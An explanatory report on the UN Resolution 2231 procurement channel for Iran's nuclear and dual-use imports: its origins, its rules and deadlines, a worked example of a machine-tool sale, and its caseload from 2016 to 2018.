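# The procurement channel for Iran's nuclear and dual-use imports under UN Security Council Resolution 2231

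## How Iran bought nuclear goods before 2015, and what the nuclear deal changed

The procurement channel was the procedure through which governments asked the UN Security Council for permission to sell Iran nuclear goods, or industrial goods that could also serve a nuclear programme. It ran from January 2016 until September 2025, when UN sanctions on Iran returned in disputed circumstances. The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015, usually called the nuclear deal, established the channel. Under the deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States negotiated it with Iran, and the European Union coordinated the talks. Six days after the talks ended, the Security Council endorsed the deal in *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, and Annex B of the resolution made the channel binding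 on every state.

The Council had banned most of these sales since 2006, and Iran had gone on buying.

### Goods with two uses

Dual-use goods have ordinary industrial uses but could also serve a nuclear programme. They matter in Iran's case chiefly because Iran enriches uranium with gas centrifuges, and building thousands of these machines takes materials and parts that a maker of aircraft or microchips might also order. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A centrifuge spins uranium in gas form inside a thin tube, fast enough that the heavier uranium atoms drift towards the wall, and a long series of centrifuges gradually raises the share of uranium-235. Fuel for most power stations needs 3 to 5% uranium-235, while a bomb needs around 90%, which the same machines can produce.

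The Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of 48 governments that coordinate their export rules, keeps two control lists. The Part 1 list covers items made specially for nuclear use, such as nuclear material, reactors and enrichment plants, according to the group's explainer *What is the difference between the Part 1 and Part 2 Guidelines?* The sale of any item on this list triggers safeguards, meaning inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Part 2 list covers dual-use goods and dates from 1991–92. *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* says the group created it because a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had bought unlisted dual-use goods for a secret weapons programme and used them to build items on the Part 1 list. The group does not name the country, which was Iraq. The IAEA publishes both lists under the document number INFCIRC/254. Governments adopt them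 voluntarily and apply them through their own laws, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains, so the lists alone do not bind countries outside the group.

Most entries on the Part 2 list turn on a technical threshold. Take carbon fibre. The stress in the wall of a thin spinning tube equals the density of the material multiplied by the square of the wall's speed, so the fastest tubes need a material that is strong for its weight. The list measures exactly that. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), carbon fibre needs a licence if its tensile strength, divided by its weight per unit of volume, reaches 235,000 metres. The unit looks odd but has a plain meaning: it is the length of fibre that could hang from one end before it snapped under its own weight. (A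 second test, for stiffness, catches other grades.)

In December 2012 a state seized 7,200 kg of carbon fibre from a ship bound for Iran. The *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2014), by the UN investigators who monitored the sanctions, gives the fibre's strength as 4,900 megapascals. At a typical density of 1.8 grams per cubic centimetre, that is a specific strength of about 277,000 metres, well above the control threshold. Iran wanted high-grade fibre for the rotors of some of its centrifuges because of its ratio of strength to weight, which is also why aerospace firms use it.

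Frequency converters are harder to classify. They change the frequency of mains current to control a motor's speed, and factories use them to run machine tools and pumps. Iran's centrifuges need about 1,000 hertz. The Part 2 list covers converters above a small minimum power that reach 600 hertz and hold the frequency to within 0.2%. In November 2012 a state stopped several hundred converters on their way to Iran. Their specifications went up to only 400 hertz, so the list did not cover them. Several experts told the UN Panel of Experts that upgrading some of them would not be difficult, but the manufacturer said it was impossible.

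Vacuum pumps also have both nuclear and civilian uses. A centrifuge rotor must spin in a near-vacuum because air would drag on it, and makers of microchips and coated glass need near-vacuums too. The list covers only pumps with an inlet at least 38 cm across that can move 15 cubic metres of gas a second and reduce the pressure to roughly a ten-millionth of atmospheric pressure. Smaller pumps, which are not on the list, are still useful to both factories and nuclear programmes.

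### Buying through third countries

Before 2003, much of Iran's nuclear and missile work relied on goods and help obtained covertly through front companies, universities and diplomatic channels, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 1)*. The UN Security Council banned this trade in December 2006 with Resolution 1737 and gave oversight to a committee of its own members, the 1737 Committee. In 2010 the Council added the Panel of Experts, eight specialists who inspected seized cargo, traced the paperwork and reported to the committee.

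The *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2015) describes an attempt to ship a frequency converter to Iran through intermediaries. In 2011 a Finnish manufacturer agreed to sell the converter to an engineering company in Pakistan. Finnish law required no export licence for it. The Pakistani freight forwarder, the firm arranging the shipment, then asked for the recipient on the air waybill to be changed to Farayand Pas Company in Tehran. The Finnish forwarder made the change and deliberately hid it from the manufacturer. The airline refused the cargo because its customs code pointed to the UN list of prohibited items. The forwarders then sent it to a trading company in Dubai, where customs officers noticed that the documents did not match and impounded it. The Pakistani company asked the manufacturer for a new invoice naming the Dubai trader as the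 buyer. The manufacturer refused, and the case led to no convictions.

An airline and a customs desk stopped that sale, which had not needed approval from a licensing office. The UN Panel of Experts used the case to warn about "ex works" contracts, under which the buyer collects the goods at the seller's premises and handles export clearance. The buyer's forwarder can then redirect the cargo without having to tell the seller.

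Front companies were another way to hide the customer. Some existed only to buy for banned programmes, while others also did real business. Together they were a tiny fraction of the firms on any company register. In 2014 the UN Panel of Experts described a document from the files of a network that bought parts for Iran's heavy-water reactor at Arak. It contained technical specifications for the reactor complex and an instruction that the purchaser should appear as a "chemical and petrochemical company". This was a good disguise because Iran has a large petrochemical industry, and some of the valves it uses resemble those in a nuclear plant.

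The Panel investigated 30 cases in the year to June 2014. All involved dual-use goods, but only three of the items met the thresholds on the control lists. States had stopped the others under catch-all rules, which let a government block an unlisted item because it suspects the user or the intended use. The Panel could link few of these shipments to a banned programme itself. For the rest, the alleged link was based on intelligence from the states that seized the goods.

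Reported cases were already falling before the nuclear deal. One government that had often intercepted Iranian purchases told the UN Panel of Experts that it had made only two seizures in the second half of 2013. In June 2015, weeks before negotiators concluded the deal, the Panel said that states had reported no new violations to it in the past year, and called the fall in reporting "drastic". It said that Iran might be buying less, or that some governments might have decided not to report violations for fear of upsetting the negotiations, but it did not choose between these explanations.

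Each explanation has some support. Iran was keeping to an interim agreement on its nuclear work at the time, which would be consistent with buying less. Reports of seizures also reached the Panel months to years late, so the most recent record would be thinner whatever Iran did. But some governments told the Panel, without giving evidence, that Iran's methods had hardly changed. Britain wrote in April 2015 that it knew of an active procurement network associated with two Iranian centrifuge companies. Another state described an attempt that January to buy compressors with false papers, but the manufacturer's parent company later said it could find no record of any such request. Both accounts arrived too late for the Panel to check them before it finished its report.

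Arms transfers offer a better clue. States reported none from Iran that year either, although the president of Iraq's Kurdistan region had said at a press conference with Iran's foreign minister that Iran had supplied weapons to his government. This lends some support to the second explanation, because it shows that transfers could go unreported to the 1737 Committee, but it does not establish what Iran was or was not buying for its centrifuges.

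### The bargain of 2015

Resolution 2231 lifted the earlier UN sanctions only after the IAEA reported that Iran had made a first set of cuts to its nuclear programme. The report came on 16 January 2016. The earlier sanctions resolutions then ended, as did the 1737 Committee and the Panel of Experts they had created. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2224 (2015)*, adopted six weeks before Resolution 2231, had extended the Panel's mandate to July 2016, so the Panel ended early.

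Case-by-case approval replaced the ban. Under Annex B, any state could sell Iran goods on the Part 1 and Part 2 lists if the Security Council approved each sale in advance. The rule also covered related services, such as training and finance, and Iranian stakes in uranium mining abroad. It applied to civilian trade too, so an Iranian car factory needed the Council's approval to buy a listed machine tool, just as the country's atomic energy organisation did. Unlisted goods needed approval only if the exporting state judged that they could contribute to enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water work outside the terms of the deal. This left much to the judgement of exporting states, since nine in ten of the cases the Panel had examined in 2013–14 involved goods below the thresholds for listing.

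The arrangement was due to end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, according to the UN Security Council's *Implementation of Security Council Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2016), a briefing for member states. The approval requirement could be replaced sooner by ten working days' notice of each sale if the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. The arrangement could also end through a procedure that diplomats called snapback. Any state in the deal could complain of serious non-performance, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

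Three new bodies shared the work. The Joint Commission, made up of Iran, the six powers and the European Union as coordinator, sent the Council a recommendation on each proposed sale. Its Procurement Working Group, where experts from Iran and the six powers met in Vienna, reviewed the proposals within fixed deadlines. Each year the Council chose one of its members, represented by its ambassador, as Facilitator to oversee the Council's work on the resolution. No standing team of investigators replaced the Panel.

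Iran wanted lawful trade, and in the preface to the deal it looked forward to an end to nuclear-related sanctions and to a nuclear programme that would grow into a commercial one after the first years of limits. The channel gave Iran a legal way to import what such a programme needed. The UN Security Council asked the Joint Commission to examine proposals "with a view to recommending approval" wherever they fitted the deal. After nine years under a ban, Iran now had a seat in the group that examined its purchases.

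The other parties wanted to see what Iran was buying. An application had to name the exporter, the importer, the use and the place of use, and include an end-use certificate, a statement signed by an Iranian authority. The Washington Institute regards this transparency as the purpose of the channel, given Iran's past conduct. In theory, the channel would also make it harder for Iran to explain secret purchases of carbon fibre, since it could now apply to buy it openly.

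These aims were hard to reconcile. Behzad Saberi, Iran's representative in the Procurement Working Group, told a meeting in Vienna in June 2017 that the channel had been among the last parts of the deal to be agreed, because the parties had started from mutually exclusive positions. His remarks appear in *The JCPOA Procurement Channel* (2017), an account by VCDNP, the Vienna research centre that hosted the meeting.

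According to the Washington Institute, Iran insisted during the talks that the exporting state should be the one to apply for approval, and Resolution 2231 requires this. The institute considers the rule one of the channel's weaknesses, since Iran could have refused any listed goods that arrived without approval. The text of the deal gives that criticism some support, because it committed all the parties, including Iran, to take part in listed transfers only after the Joint Commission and the Security Council had approved them. But the application had to come from the seller's government, which would not send one if it had never heard of the channel or did not know what its exporters were shipping.

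## How a proposal was decided: the rules of 2015 and January 2016

Iran and the six powers agreed to create a procurement channel well before they worked out how to run it. An American summary of the April 2015 framework agreement mentioned one, but Project Alpha's *An architecture for controlling nuclear-related trade with Iran* (2015), from a group at King's College London, described its scope and operation as largely unresolved. The final text of the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), set the voting rules and deadlines in July but left much else open. Albright and Stricker (2015), of the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, called the channel one of the deal's most complex provisions in *Preliminary Assessment of the JCPOA Procurement Channel*. In mid-December, American experts were still meeting Iran and the other parties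 to set up the channel, according to Mull (2015), the US official who coordinated the work, in *Ambassador Stephen D. Mull's Remarks*.

The Joint Commission approved the working procedures on 14 January 2016, two days before the channel opened. The JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016) contains a timetable, two model forms and advice for governments, and the commission updated the documents twice later that year. Two older texts lie behind it. Annex B of Resolution 2231 defines the transfers that needed approval, and the EEAS's *Annex IV*, the part of the nuclear deal on the Joint Commission, sets out how its members voted. (The EEAS is the EU's diplomatic service, which publishes the text.)

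### What needed approval

A government needed the Council's approval before listed goods could be sold to Iran from its territory or by its nationals anywhere, or carried to Iran on ships or aircraft under its flag. This applied wherever the goods came from and whether they went to Iran directly or indirectly.

Covering civilian industry addressed a worry that predated the deal. In *Provisions to Limit Future Iranian Illicit Procurements for Its Nuclear Programs*, Heinonen and Albright (2014) reported a concern that Iran could exploit an exemption for civilian industry to buy goods for banned programmes, including missiles. They also expected controls beyond the nuclear programme to be very difficult to establish.

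For unlisted goods, the exporting state had to judge the risk, and the founding texts word the test differently. The UN Security Council's test in Annex B covers only enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water work. The wider test in Annex IV covers goods that could contribute to any activity inconsistent with the deal. The difference could have mattered for weapons research. The deal restricted Iran's use of certain high-speed cameras for studying explosions, so an unlisted camera suited to that work would seem to meet only the wider test. The JCPOA Joint Commission used the narrower wording in its application form and the wider wording in its advice to governments.

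The rule on related services covered the supply, manufacture and use of listed goods, so a foreign engineer might have needed clearance just to teach Iranian operators to run a listed machine. The rule on Iranian stakes abroad covered uranium mines and businesses that produced or used nuclear materials and technology on the Part 1 list.

### What needed only notification

Some sales needed no approval if the seller's government reported them. The broadest exemption was for light-water reactors, such as the one at Iran's Bushehr power station, which use ordinary water and low-enriched fuel. A government could supply equipment for these reactors, low-enriched uranium in finished fuel assemblies, and dual-use goods exclusively for use in them. It had to notify the Security Council within ten days after the transfer.

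The other exemptions covered work that the deal called for. Iran was to modify two chains of centrifuges at Fordow, an underground enrichment plant, to make stable isotopes instead of enriched uranium. It was also to rebuild the heavy-water reactor at Arak to a new design, and to export enriched uranium above a limit of 300 kg in return for natural uranium. For these projects, a government had to give both the Council and the Joint Commission ten days' notice.

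Even for exempt sales, the seller's government had to follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, have the right to check how and where Iran used the goods, and report any listed items to the IAEA within ten days of supply.

The Washington Institute regards the three projects as good for non-proliferation because Fordow would stop enriching uranium, the redesigned Arak reactor would produce less weapons-grade plutonium, and the swaps would reduce Iran's stock of enriched uranium. Requiring approval would also have let any one participant hold up steps that the deal required.

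The exemptions for Fordow and Arak troubled the critics most. Russia was to do the work at Fordow, and China was to help redesign Arak. According to Albright and Stricker, in *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* (2016, updated 2017), Russia pressed for the exemptions with China's support, and the United States and the Europeans conceded. One notification concerned an Iranian delegation's visit to Russia to discuss isotope technology, and Albright and Stricker warned that such visits could be used to pass on knowledge about uranium enrichment centrifuges. They offered no evidence that this had happened, but their complaint about the procedure is sound, because the other governments got ten days' notice of a transfer but no vote on it. A government that thought a transfer broke the deal could take it to the Joint Commission as a dispute, which is a much more serious step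 than rejecting an application.

Albright and Stricker found the exemption for Bushehr less worrying. The Cipher Brief's *Don't Rely on Iran's Good Intentions* objects to it because the deal put no limit on the size of Iran's light-water programme. The seller's government also first decided whether a pump or a valve was exclusively for a light-water reactor. The exemptions remained in use after applications stopped coming in. Between late June 2022 and a report near the end of that year, the United Nations (2022) recorded eight notifications and no new proposals.

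### A milling machine for Tabriz

Suppose a German firm agrees to sell a milling machine to an Iranian car-parts maker with its head office in Tehran and its plant in Tabriz. The sale is invented but plausible. By mid-2017 governments had submitted 16 proposals, about two-thirds of them from Germany, and Albright and Stricker counted six in which the car industry was the declared user. The goods included several types of machine tool.

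The firm first has to find out whether its machine is on the Part 2 list. An ordinary milling machine moves along three straight axes, while a five-axis machine can also tilt and turn. It can therefore cut a complicated curved part in one go, which is useful for both engines and precise nuclear components. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), a later edition of the list, covers milling machines that can control five axes at once, have at least two rotary axes for shaping, or position themselves to better than 6 micrometres along any straight axis (less than a tenth of the width of a typical human hair). The list exempts special-purpose machines that can make only gears, crankshafts or camshafts. The German firm could therefore sell the plant a dedicated crankshaft machine without the Council's approval, but would need approval to sell it a general-purpose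 five-axis machine.

A firm had to apply to its own government for an export licence, and the government would then send the proposal to the Security Council. The Council did not answer enquiries from companies, so every government whose firms might sell to Iran needed a procedure for identifying such sales and forwarding the proposals. The Wisconsin Project's *New Guidance on U.N. Procurement Channel Raises Larger Questions*, written about two months after the channel opened, doubted that many governments had had time to create one.

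One proposal could cover several countries. The first state to take part in the sale applied. If the machine crossed Turkey and an Austrian bank financed the sale, neither Turkey nor Austria had to submit its own proposal. Germany only had to supply the details before the activity took place.

Besides the end-use certificate and the details of the buyer, the seller and the use, the proposal needed the export licence number, the contract date and the transport details. The government could send these last three later, but before the machine left. The proposal also had to describe the machine, and the JCPOA Joint Commission warned against descriptions as vague as "tools". The Commission also asked for the exact place of use, which here was the plant in Tabriz, even though the order came from Tehran. Brokers and freight forwarders went on a separate sheet, and the value of the goods was optional.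 If the buyer, the use or the quantity changed during the review, the government might have to start again. An incomplete proposal would probably fail.

Governments sent all this by email. Western members of the working group had wanted a compulsory electronic form, according to Albright and Stricker, but Russia objected and the form stayed optional.

### Who signed the end-use certificate

The Atomic Energy Organisation of Iran signed the certificate for goods meant for the nuclear programme. Iran was to name the authority that would sign for other civilian goods. The Wisconsin Project understood from the first public guidance that this would be the foreign ministry, but the Joint Commission's updated documents name the Ministry of Industry, Mine and Trade. That ministry would therefore sign for the milling machine.

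The model certificate required two signatures, in ink on official paper. The car-parts company would sign first, promising to use the machine only as declared, to keep it and any copies away from weapons of mass destruction, and to let Germany check. The ministry would then repeat these promises on Iran's behalf and add that nobody would transfer the machine within Iran without Germany's consent. The consent clause was stricter than the ordinary guidelines for dual-use goods, which require the supplier's consent only for transfers to a third country.

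Even goods sent to Iran for a short time needed a certificate. An exporter who wanted to show a listed machine at a trade fair in Tehran had to go through the full procedure, though the working group agreed to try to handle such cases faster.

The certificate's reliability depended on Iran's government, which signed it and whose purchases the channel was supposed to make visible. The certificate did record the declared use and location, so an inspector would have specific claims to check. It also left little room for military buyers, because the form had one box for the nuclear programme and one for non-nuclear civilian use, and the signatory could tick only one.

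Albright and Stricker report that during a trial run in December 2015 Iran argued, with Russian support, that the working group had no say over anything military. Annex IV gives this argument some support, since it refers to dual-use goods for the nuclear programme or for "non-nuclear civilian end-use". But Annex B contains no such limit, so a listed machine needed the Council's approval whoever was going to use it. Even if Iran had won the argument, its missile makers would not have gained a legal way to buy one. The more serious danger was that a military buyer would pose as a civilian one, and Albright and Stricker name the car industry among the sectors that Iran had used as cover.

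### The clock in Vienna

The UN Secretariat passed each proposal to the Joint Commission's coordinator, an EU official, and to all 15 members of the Council, who could comment on it. If a proposal arrived in one of the UN's other official languages, it was translated first, and the time this took did not count towards the deadline. The coordinator then had one working day to forward the proposal to the seven governments in the Procurement Working Group. The EU chaired the group but had no vote on these transfers.

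The IAEA also received proposals for the nuclear programme, and the working group could invite it to attend as an observer. The IAEA would not receive the proposal for the milling machine, because the declared user was a car-parts plant. Germany would give the IAEA its first official notice of the sale within ten days of the transfer.

Each of the seven governments had 20 working days to approve the proposal, reject it or ask for more time. Germany had the same vote as the others, although the exporter was German. If all seven approved, the coordinator sent the Council a positive recommendation within one working day. If one government asked for more time, the period was extended to 30 working days, unless another had already rejected the proposal.

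The rules required each government to answer by day 20, but a government could not block a sale by failing to answer. If nobody had objected by day 30, the Joint Commission recommended approval.

A single objection could block a proposal. Suppose that France asked for more time on day 20, and that on day 30 the United States rejected the sale because it suspected that the plant's owner had links to the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's parallel military force. Any two participants would then have five working days to request a review by the Joint Commission. Germany, which wanted the sale, and Iran, which wanted the machine, might do so. The commission would have ten working days to decide by consensus. The same seven governments had votes there, so the United States could block the sale again unless the sale's supporters changed its mind during the review.

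If the United States relented, the recommendation went to the Security Council, which had five working days to reject it. The longest route therefore took about 50 working days, or ten weeks.

| Stage | Working days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First review by the working group | 20 | 20 |
| Extension, if one participant asks | 10 | 30 |
| Time for two participants to request a review | 5 | 35 |
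| Review by the Joint Commission | 10 | 45 |
| Time for the Council to reject the recommendation | 5 | 50 |

A sale that nobody questioned could be approved in 25 working days or fewer, not counting translation, the occasional day spent forwarding papers, and the time the seller's government spent on its own licence. By July 2017, proposals were taking 46 calendar days on average, according to the UN Security Council.

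In Resolution 2231, the UN Security Council asked for a recommendation within 20 working days, or 30 if extended, and made no allowance for a review. But Annex IV allows 35 days, or 45 after a review. The January procedures followed the Annex IV limits.

### Five days in New York

A sale could go ahead without a Council vote. Under the UN Security Council's *Security Council tasks under Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2016), a recommendation took effect after five working days unless the Council had adopted a resolution to reject it. Any member could ask for a vote and was expected to explain why.

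Stopping a sale at this stage was very hard because it took a Council resolution, which needs nine of the 15 votes and which any of the five permanent members can veto. All five also sat in the working group in Vienna, where any of them could stop a sale far more easily, with a single objection. Council members without a seat there could only comment and try to gather votes. The Washington Institute points out that once the Council had approved a sale, only a Council resolution could undo it.

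Negative recommendations took effect in the same way. If the United States had blocked the milling machine, it could also have vetoed any attempt in the Council to overrule its objection. Germany and Iran had no veto in the Council, so in principle it could have set aside an objection from either of them. It is not clear, however, that rejecting a negative recommendation would have amounted to approving the sale.

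Participants could send questions to the seller's government through the coordinator. After a refusal, that government could apply again, quoting the original reference number. After an approval, it received a letter that the exporter could show to customs officers and others along the route.

### Who could check the machine after delivery

Once the machine was in Tabriz, Germany had the right to check on it, because Iran had agreed to let the exporting state verify the use of any Part 2 goods that came through the channel. For Part 1 goods, such as reactor components, Iran had to give the IAEA access to the places where it meant to use them.

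The texts give no reason for this split, but it follows existing practice. IAEA inspectors already visited Iran's declared nuclear sites, where most Part 1 goods would end up, whereas a car-parts plant would not normally hold nuclear material for them to inspect. The drawback was that the least experienced inspectors checked the goods easiest to divert. A government that sold one machine tool to Iran might have no officials trained to do inspections.

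The Joint Commission tried to make up for this by offering to supply experts if the exporting state asked for them, or if the Commission thought when approving a sale that they were needed. The other members of the working group had no right to visit Tabriz themselves, even if they had approved the sale reluctantly.

Annex B required Germany to have "a right to verify the end-use" and to be able to exercise it, but did not require Germany to carry out a check. The exporting state and Iran had to agree the details. The application form had an optional space for describing what they had agreed, so a ticked box might be the only evidence most reviewers had that a check would take place.

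As of August 2017, Albright and Stricker knew of no reported case of a country carrying out a check. Checks may have gone unreported because UN confidentiality rules covered the channel's work. But they doubted that many exporting states, particularly China, would send anyone. They wanted any member of the working group to be able to inspect dual-use goods, and they wanted governments to encourage the IAEA to ask for access during its other inspections.

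Their proposal would have removed the dependence on one exporting state. Still, whoever made the visit could confirm only that the machine was in the Tabriz plant and perhaps look through its job records. It would be much harder to show that the machine had never cut a centrifuge part.

### A veto for each reviewer

Governments that distrusted Iran had good reason to want the voting rule, because any one of them could block a purchase. A British objection, for example, would stop a sale even if Russia, China and Iran all supported it. By contrast, Annex IV allowed five of the eight participants to settle a dispute over whether IAEA inspectors could enter a suspect site.

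The deadlines and the rule on silence protected Iran. Without them, a hostile government could have blocked every sale by never answering, without openly refusing. The Council had asked for a "detailed and thorough review", but it had also asked the reviewers to look for ways to approve whatever the deal allowed.

Outside critics disagreed about whether the process would be too slow or too fast. The Wisconsin Project expected stalling at each of its many layers and feared that too many requests would overwhelm the working group. Albright and Stricker thought that reviewers had too little time and wanted them to have several more weeks. Officials told them that each agency in a government typically had one to five days to look at a proposal, which is not long to trace the ownership of an Iranian company.

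The complaint about haste is the more convincing, but a government that had run out of time could always say no and let the exporter's government apply again. Albright and Stricker advised Washington and the Europeans to do this. A sale could go through by default only if every sceptical government failed to answer. Albright and Stricker also wanted Washington to presume against approval, at least until the channel was better established, unless the buyer had no military ties and reliable checks would follow. That policy would have been hard to reconcile with the Council's request, and Iran could fairly have complained that the legal route was open in name only.

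Some reviewers also wanted more information about the buyers. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, governments should consider whether a buyer has a record of secret purchasing and whether an earlier sale to it was refused. The application form had no space for earlier refusals. According to Albright and Stricker, Russia proposed disregarding existing refusals, which would have given Iranian firms a fresh start and deprived the reviewers of years of other governments' findings. Their account relies largely on unnamed officials from the six powers, and Russia may well have described its proposal differently.

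### Iran among the reviewers

Iran had a seat even though buyers do not usually help decide on their own export licences. The seat gave it less power over approvals than it might seem, because any of the other six members could reject a sale that Iran supported. Iran could also block a purchase by an Iranian firm without using its vote, by refusing to sign the certificate that every proposal required.

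Iran gained a view of the process, because the coordinator passed each government's approval or rejection on to all the others. Iran therefore learned who had objected to which buyer, and over time it could have worked out which companies had attracted attention. A government that objected because of secret intelligence had to let the buyer's own government see the objection. The rules took some account of this by requiring an objector to give reasons only "as appropriate" and allowing it to protect confidential information. In practice, a government could refuse without a useful explanation, which protected its sources and left Iran unable to tell a real concern from an excuse.

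The arrangement also helped the other participants. They normally met every three weeks, and at each meeting they could question an Iranian official about, for example, a factory in Tabriz. Because Iran took part in each decision, it could not easily claim later that it had not known the terms of a sale.

### Goods that nobody submitted

Everything so far assumes that the German firm recognised that its machine was listed. Apart from the exemptions, the channel covered only listed goods and whatever else an exporting state decided to send, so the reviewers in Vienna saw a sale only after someone else had classified it. Mull (2016), in *Testimony of Ambassador Stephen D. Mull*, overstated this coverage when he told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2016 that any goods potentially usable for nuclear purposes now had to go through the channel, "creating yet another layer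 of transparency and monitoring".

The classification of a machine tool often begins with its manufacturer. Under the IAEA text, a maker can measure five machines of the same model, average the results, and give its government that figure instead of testing each machine. A milling machine that averages 5.9 micrometres is on the list, while a three-axis one that averages 6.1 is not. Under the same text, if a milling machine falls outside the controls but achieves 8 micrometres or better, the maker should have to reaffirm its accuracy every 18 months. This requirement works where a licensing office keeps track of manufacturers.

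Germany has such an office. Albright and Stricker were more concerned about what they called a surprising number of countries with weak export controls or practically none. They suggested telling every government which unlisted goods Iran sought most often. They also wanted Iran to report the requests it made to foreign suppliers, which it had no duty to do. This reporting would have closed much of the gap, because Iran knew what it had requested, but the reform required Iran's consent.

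The working group offered guidance and aimed to answer questions within nine working days. It could tell a government whether a particular sale fell under the rules if all seven members agreed. But a government would ask only if it already suspected that the sale needed approval.

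## Few requests, January 2016 to June 2018, and the reasons offered

Governments sent the Security Council 37 proposals in the channel's first 29 months, a little over one a month. The channel had been open for more than three months when the first one arrived, on 26 April 2016, and the government behind it withdrew it five weeks later, according to Oyarzun Marchesi (2016), in *Letter dated 25 July 2016 from the Security Council Facilitator*. Cardi (2017), in *Letter dated 17 January 2017 from the Security Council Facilitator*, dates the first approvals to 17 November 2016, when the Council cleared two sales of dual-use goods. (Oyarzun Marchesi, Spain's ambassador, was the first Facilitator. Italy's ambassador, Cardi, took over in 2017, and Karel van Oosterom of the Netherlands in 2018.)

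### The count

From July 2016, the Joint Commission's six-monthly reports give the number of proposals and the number of states that submitted them. The Facilitator forwarded each report with a covering letter: Oyarzun Marchesi's *Letter dated 27 December 2016 from the Security Council Facilitator* (2016), Cardi's *Letter dated 13 June 2017 from the Security Council Facilitator* (2017) and *Lettre datée du 1er décembre 2017* (2017), and van Oosterom's *Letter dated 12 June 2018 from the Security Council Facilitator* (2018).

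| Period | Proposals | Proposing states | Approved | Rejected | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to July 2016 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| July to December 2016 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| December 2016 to June 2017 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| June to November 2017 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| December 2017 to June 2018 | 13 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Later outcomes of pending proposals | | | +4 | +1 | +1 | −6 |
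| Total | 37 | 5 | 24 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

The table includes the second-last row because the Joint Commission counted only the proposals that arrived in each period. Its own figures add up to 20 approvals, two rejections and six withdrawals, with nine proposals pending. Two of those nine date from December 2016. The Council must have approved both in early 2017, because the United Nations' *Third report of the Secretary-General* (2017) gives ten approvals by that June, two more than the Joint Commission's reports show. According to Cardi's (2017) *Letter dated 15 December 2017 from the Security Council Facilitator*, the Council approved two of the four proposals pending in June 2017 and rejected one, and a government withdrew the other.

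The result matches the totals in van Oosterom's *Letter dated 21 June 2018 from the Security Council Facilitator* (2018). *Illicit Nuclear Trade Continues Despite Procurement Channel* (Lincy and Mostatabi, 2018) lists two rejections instead of three, but its figures add up to only 36.

Of the 34 completed proposals, 24 were approved, seven were withdrawn and three were rejected. In each period the Council's decisions matched the Joint Commission's recommendations, so the Council's five-day review seems never to have changed an outcome. A government that expects an objection has a reason to withdraw first, so the three rejections may understate how often reviewers resisted a sale.

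### Car plants, can makers and trade fairs

Albright and Stricker identified the declared users in the first 16 proposals. Six proposals were for the car industry, two were for oil and gas, and one each was for makers of aluminium cans, medicines, dental products and cement. Another was for the nuclear programme, and the other three were for exhibitions.

The goods included machine tools, capacitors, a plunger pump, carbon fibre, frequency changers and a coordinate measuring machine, which checks the dimensions of finished parts. Before the deal, states had seized carbon fibre and frequency changers bound for Iran, but Iranian buyers were now asking for both openly. Some of the equipment seems to have been of a kind that Germany had refused to license before 2016.

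The first proposal, withdrawn in June 2016, was for an exhibition. The Joint Commission did not explain how the rules applied to goods that would leave Iran again until that September. Governments proposed two more exhibition loans in the first five months of 2017. Firms that lend machines to trade fairs are looking for customers, so at least a few foreign manufacturers thought potential sales in Iran justified the paperwork.

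The Facilitators gave the number of proposing states but did not name them. In July 2017 the UN Security Council showed member states a chart of the 18 proposals received by then. Fifteen came from the UN's Western European and Others group, most of them from Germany, and the other three came from its Eastern European and Asia-Pacific groups. Russia sent the only proposal for the nuclear programme, an offer of natural uranium in exchange for Iranian heavy water.

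That was almost certainly the proposal for Part 1 goods that the Council received on 15 November 2016 and approved on 28 December. Two weeks later, Iran's atomic energy organisation announced that 130 tons of Russian uranium would soon arrive and that every member of the Joint Commission had agreed to the purchase (Majidyar, 2017, *Iran Will Receive 130-Ton Uranium Shipment from Russia*).

### Kazakhstan's 950 tonnes

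Iran also wanted a much larger amount of uranium from Kazakhstan. In February 2017 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said Iran planned to buy 950 tonnes of uranium concentrate (yellowcake) over three years. According to Reuters' *Iran plans to buy Kazakh uranium ore* (2017), about 650 tonnes would come in two shipments over two years, and another 300 tonnes would come in the third year and go back to Kazakhstan after enrichment. Salehi said five members of the committee overseeing the deal had agreed in writing, but Britain had changed its mind at the last moment because of the American election and problems in the Middle East.

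In March he gave a slightly different account, reported in Tasnim News Agency's *Iran Nuclear Chief Lambasts UK Conduct in Yellowcake Contract* (2017). He now put the amount at 900 tons and said the parties had signed the contract in Frankfurt, at a meeting attended by the former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz, before Britain pulled out. Reuters had no immediate response from Britain to his February remarks.

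The deal did not limit how much uranium ore Iran could buy, but Iran had little immediate use for as much as Kazakhstan would have supplied. Making one kilogram of uranium enriched to 3.67%, the deal's ceiling, takes about eight kilograms of natural uranium, so filling Iran's 300 kg allowance once would take about two and a half tonnes. Much of the Kazakh uranium would have gone into reserve for a larger programme later, and Salehi spoke of adding it to Iran's stockpile. A cautious government therefore had a reason to object regardless of the American election's outcome.

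Accounts differ on whether Kazakhstan ever applied. *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 2)* (DeLozier and Henderson, 2018) describes the sale as a request to the channel that failed because of Britain. Albright and Stricker, citing unnamed sources, report that Kazakhstan never submitted a proposal, because the six powers advised it that the sale would not be approved.

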